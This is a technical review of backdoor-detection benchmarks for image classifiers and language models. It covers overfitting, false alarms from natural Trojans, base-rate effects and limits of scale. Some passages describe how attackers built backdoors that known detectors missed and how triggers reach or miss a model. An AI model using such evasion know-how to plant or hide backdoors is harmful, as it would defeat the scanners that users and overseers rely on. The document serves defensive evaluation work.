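| Trojan Detection Challenge | Image classifiers | Poisoned data, with extra training to hide the backdoor | No |
| BackdoorBench | Mainly image classifiers | Poisoned data, sometimes with control over training | No |
| BackdoorLLM | Language models | Poisoned data, edited weights, altered activations, poisoned prompts | No |

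TrojAI deliberately left out structural backdoors, and the original attack sets of the other three benchmarks don't include them either. A high score on any of the four is therefore no evidence that a scanner can find a structural backdoor.

### Overfitting to one round

A detector can do well in one TrojAI round and badly in another with the same task. The evaluators ran detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. The Purdue team's August detectors did well on the August models, worse on the December ones and poorly on the February ones. A University of California San Diego team did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. Some of Purdue's February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

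The evaluators also compared each detector's results on the training, test and holdout models. Many detectors did best on the training models, which is a sign of overfitting. After a poor first attempt, three of Purdue's February submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round's target.

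Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than scores on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently not let teams tune their scanners to the test set. The leaderboard scores are therefore a fair measure of performance on new models from the same round, but a much weaker guide to performance on models that someone else has trained in a different way.

### Sensitivity to training settings

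The evaluators trained a decision tree for each good detector to predict, from a model's settings, whether the detector would classify that model correctly. The choice of well-known network design or dataset often made little difference. The number of training epochs (passes through the data), the batch size and the learning rate mattered more.

In the September 2022 image round, scanners were also more accurate on models with more classes, averaging 87% on models with 15 or more and 76% on those with fewer. This makes sense for a scanner like Neural Cleanse, which has less to compare when there are few classes.

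Other patterns changed between rounds. Detectors did worse on models that were less accurate at their own task in February 2021, but worse on the more accurate ones in September 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors or the datasets could explain such differences. They also contradict themselves about poisoning in the February round. In the detailed analysis, they describe backdoors as harder to detect when more of the training data contained the trigger, but in the conclusion they list a lower share as the difficult case.

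The analysis also used only about 300 of the roughly 900 million different models that the settings in the February 2021 round allowed. It can suggest which settings to investigate, but it can't define a range in which a detector is safe to use.

Khilar's language-model scanner from November 2026 shows how a change in training can cause false alarms. The scanner looks for traces of the trigger in the weights changed by fine-tuning. Khilar had measured its false-positive rate only on models trained with one recipe, and two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate later scored 5% and 6% above the alarm threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the scanner still detected every backdoored model in that test. However, the threshold for one of the other base models was based on a single clean model.

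### Combining detectors from different teams

Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but it stays at 80% if all three make the same mistakes.

TrojAI's detectors were far from independent, partly because teams submitted many versions of the same program. Across the first nine rounds, the average correlation between two good detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87.

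The evaluators first used two kinds of regression to combine detectors, giving each detector's score a weight. A combination had the lowest cross-entropy on the test set in all nine rounds, but on the holdout set in only five. In the question-answering round, one combination's cross-entropy rose from 0.33 on the test set to 0.70 on the holdout set, slightly worse than guessing. The combinations had apparently learned from the test models, so only the holdout results show how they would do on new models.

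In a second study, the evaluators used random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. These are the cross-entropy scores on the holdout models, where lower is better:

| Combination | Images, December 2020 | Text sentiment, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Best forest from one team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Forest from all eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
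| Forest from a small selection | 0.149 | 0.218 |

A user could get most of the benefit from the small selections, which contained 5 of 17 detectors for images and 4 of 7 for text. Combining detectors from different teams clearly helped in the only two rounds the evaluators analysed. The method also needs a few hundred models already known to be clean or backdoored, which people who download a model rarely have.

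### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most tests use triggers that nearly always work. The Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, required attack success rates above 97% in the part where entrants built their own backdoors. A real attacker may settle for a less reliable trigger, since one that works one time in five still has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

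TrojAI's evaluators tested existing detectors on backdoors with a low attack success rate. For question-answering models, Reese and colleagues report a median ROC-AUC loss of less than 0.05. In the language-model round, detectors that had scored 1.0 did much worse on 12 weaker backdoors, and some did no better than guessing.

Twelve models are too few to measure precisely how much the score drops, but BAIT's theory predicts a drop because its guarantee weakens as the trigger becomes less reliable. A perfect score on strong backdoors therefore doesn't mean a scanner will do as well on weak ones, at least for language models.

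### How natural Trojans cause false alarms

Clean models also have triggers. Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), searched for them in 54 models from trusted sources, such as the official website of the software library PyTorch. They call these weaknesses inherent backdoors. Under their definition, a model has a backdoor, planted or not, if four conditions hold:

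- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- The trigger makes it give the target answer.
- The same trigger, or the same way of computing one, works on most of the inputs it is meant for.
- Adding the trigger doesn't change how a person would classify the input.

The third condition rules out most adversarial examples, which need a separate calculation for each input.

The team used 20 published backdoor attacks as a guide to what such triggers might look like. They found 315 inherent backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one case, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard image classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs to one class. The researchers compared it with a planted patch that covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a clean sentiment classifier misclassify 90% of test reviews.

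The total depends on how much the researchers allow a trigger to change an input, so a stricter limit would give a smaller number. Even so, the small patch is a serious problem for trigger inversion, because a scanner that treats an unusually small patch as evidence of tampering would likely flag that clean classifier.

Scanners also miss many natural Trojans. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), an earlier version of the study that counted 56 models, reports that existing scanners found at most 65 natural Trojans. The researchers' own tools found 315.

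TrojAI's evaluators took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors had misclassified. In most of the rounds they examined, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models, although three rounds had two or fewer such models. Reese and colleagues call them candidates for natural vulnerabilities, because a shared mistake doesn't prove that a model has a usable trigger.

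False alarms are also common on public models. *SecurityNet* (2023) tested Neural Cleanse on public benchmark models that were very unlikely to contain planted backdoors. The scanner flagged 20.9% of the models trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number pictures. The researchers inspected the reconstructed triggers and concluded that all the alarms were false. These rates were far higher than those in the original Neural Cleanse experiments, which used clean models from the scanner's developers.

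One remedy is to repair the weakness before scanning. *DECK* (2022) describes retraining models so that moving an input from one class to another requires a larger change. A leading TrojAI scanner had wrongly flagged 14 clean models. After this retraining, it flagged none of them and still caught as many backdoored models as before. But a user wouldn't know which flagged models were clean, and so would have to retrain them all.

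Such an alarm is wrong if the user wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, but the scanner may have found a real problem if the user wants to know whether an attacker could control the model with a small sticker. Benchmarks count only planted backdoors, so a scanner loses points for finding any other kind.

### What zero false alarms can show

Many scanner tests include only a few clean models. If a scanner's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarm on n clean models is

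(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate at about 21%. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing this test. The bound is not an estimate of the scanner's real rate, which could be far lower.

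| Clean models tested without a false alarm | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 6 (EliBadCode) | 39% |
| 13 (Microsoft's scanner) | 21% |
| 50 (one test of LoRA adapters) | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

BAIT's perfect score in the April 2024 TrojAI round also came from a test of only 12 models. If half of them were backdoored, a detector that ranked them at random would have had a 1 in 924 chance of a ROC-AUC of 1.0, so luck is unlikely to explain the score. But six clean models would be too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 30%.

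The calculation also assumes that the clean models are a random sample of those that users will scan. If they all came from one laboratory and one training recipe, the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. Khilar's two false alarms came from a change in the training recipe.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Backdoors are probably much rarer among downloaded models than in a benchmark. Suppose a repository has 10,000 models and 10 of them are backdoored. A scanner catches 87.8% of backdoored models, which is the rate Microsoft reported for its main test, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

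- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.878 ≈ 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about 9 of the 109 alarms, or 8%, are correct. If half of the 10,000 models were backdoored, as in TrojAI, the same scanner would raise about 4,390 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct.

The share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false-positive rate. At 0.1%, the repository scan would produce about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct. At 21%, the upper bound from 13 clean models, it would produce about 2,100 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 240 would be correct. Users cannot tell from the existing test which of these cases they would face.

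Checking the flagged models with a different scanner can remove many false alarms. If the second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, about 8 backdoored models and 1 clean one would remain flagged, so nearly 90% of the final alarms would be correct. Such independence is unlikely, because one natural Trojan, or accidental trigger, can fool several scanners. Some of TrojAI's clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams, which suggests that shared mistakes are common. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with a trusted copy of the model.

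In the example, a model that passes the scan has about a one in 8,000 chance of having a backdoor, down from one in 1,000 before the scan. The chance is this low mostly because the example assumes that backdoors were rare to begin with. The figures apply only to the kinds of backdoor in the test, and the scanner might miss every backdoor of another kind.

### Backdoors chosen by the testers

In nearly all these tests, the testers also planted the backdoors. They chose triggers that were practical to insert and models that worked well. TrojAI's evaluators set aside another 28,235 models, which were either spares or not accurate enough to release. This screening kept badly trained models from confusing the results, but users will want to scan such models too.

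Weight analysis is easier on models fine-tuned from the same original, so TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could. This was too expensive for language models, so all the language-model rounds used fine-tuned ones. These rounds reasonably represent the case where someone tampers with a copy of a public model, but they don't show whether a scanner could find a backdoor introduced during pretraining.

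### Attackers who know the scanner

A fixed benchmark can't show how well a scanner would do against an attacker who has studied the scanner. The Trojan Detection Challenge tried to measure this by asking some entrants to build backdoors that known detectors would miss. Each submission contained 200 digit recognisers. The best of three baseline detectors had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 against ordinary backdoors but only 0.49, no better than guessing, against the winning entry.

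The organisers then used the second-placed entry's method to train a new set of backdoored networks and invited the other entrants to detect them. Two entrants scored 1.00, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.60 and ABS 0.49. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that stronger detectors may still find backdoors that existing detectors miss.

However, the attackers had designed their backdoors to defeat the old detectors, and nobody tested whether they could adapt them to defeat the new ones. The final round also used only small digit recognisers. The result is encouraging for defenders who can keep improving a scanner in private, but less so for those who rely on a published scanner, because an attacker can test a model against it before releasing the model.

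### Triggers that never reach the model

A test can also go wrong before the model processes anything. Chat applications often add a chat template to what a user sends, drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long, or replace them with a summary. If the trigger was in a deleted message, the model never receives it and answers normally.

If the trigger is missing or incomplete when the message reaches the model, a tester who checks only the original message would record a failed backdoor or a successful defence, although the trial tested neither the model nor the defence. This can distort both attack success rates and the results of run-time detectors. To avoid this, the tester can record the exact tokens the model receives and exclude trials without the complete trigger. A trigger based on meaning is harder to check because it may survive in a summary that uses different words.

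Leaving these trials out gives a fair test of the model, but they still matter when evaluating the whole application. An application that always deletes early messages blocks triggers placed in them. That protection is lost if the developer changes the memory settings, and it doesn't extend to other applications that use the same model.

### The gap in size

TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and the largest in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but Reese and colleagues mention language models with a trillion parameters, more than 100 times the size of the largest TrojAI model.

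The available results don't show how well scanners would work at that scale. Weight analysis got worse as networks grew, while Microsoft's scanner showed no clear trend. Larger models cost far more to train, so a benchmark with hundreds of clean and backdoored examples may be unaffordable. Current models also often work for hours with tools and stored memory, whereas most of the tested language models answered a single prompt. The tools and memory give an attacker many more places to put a trigger.
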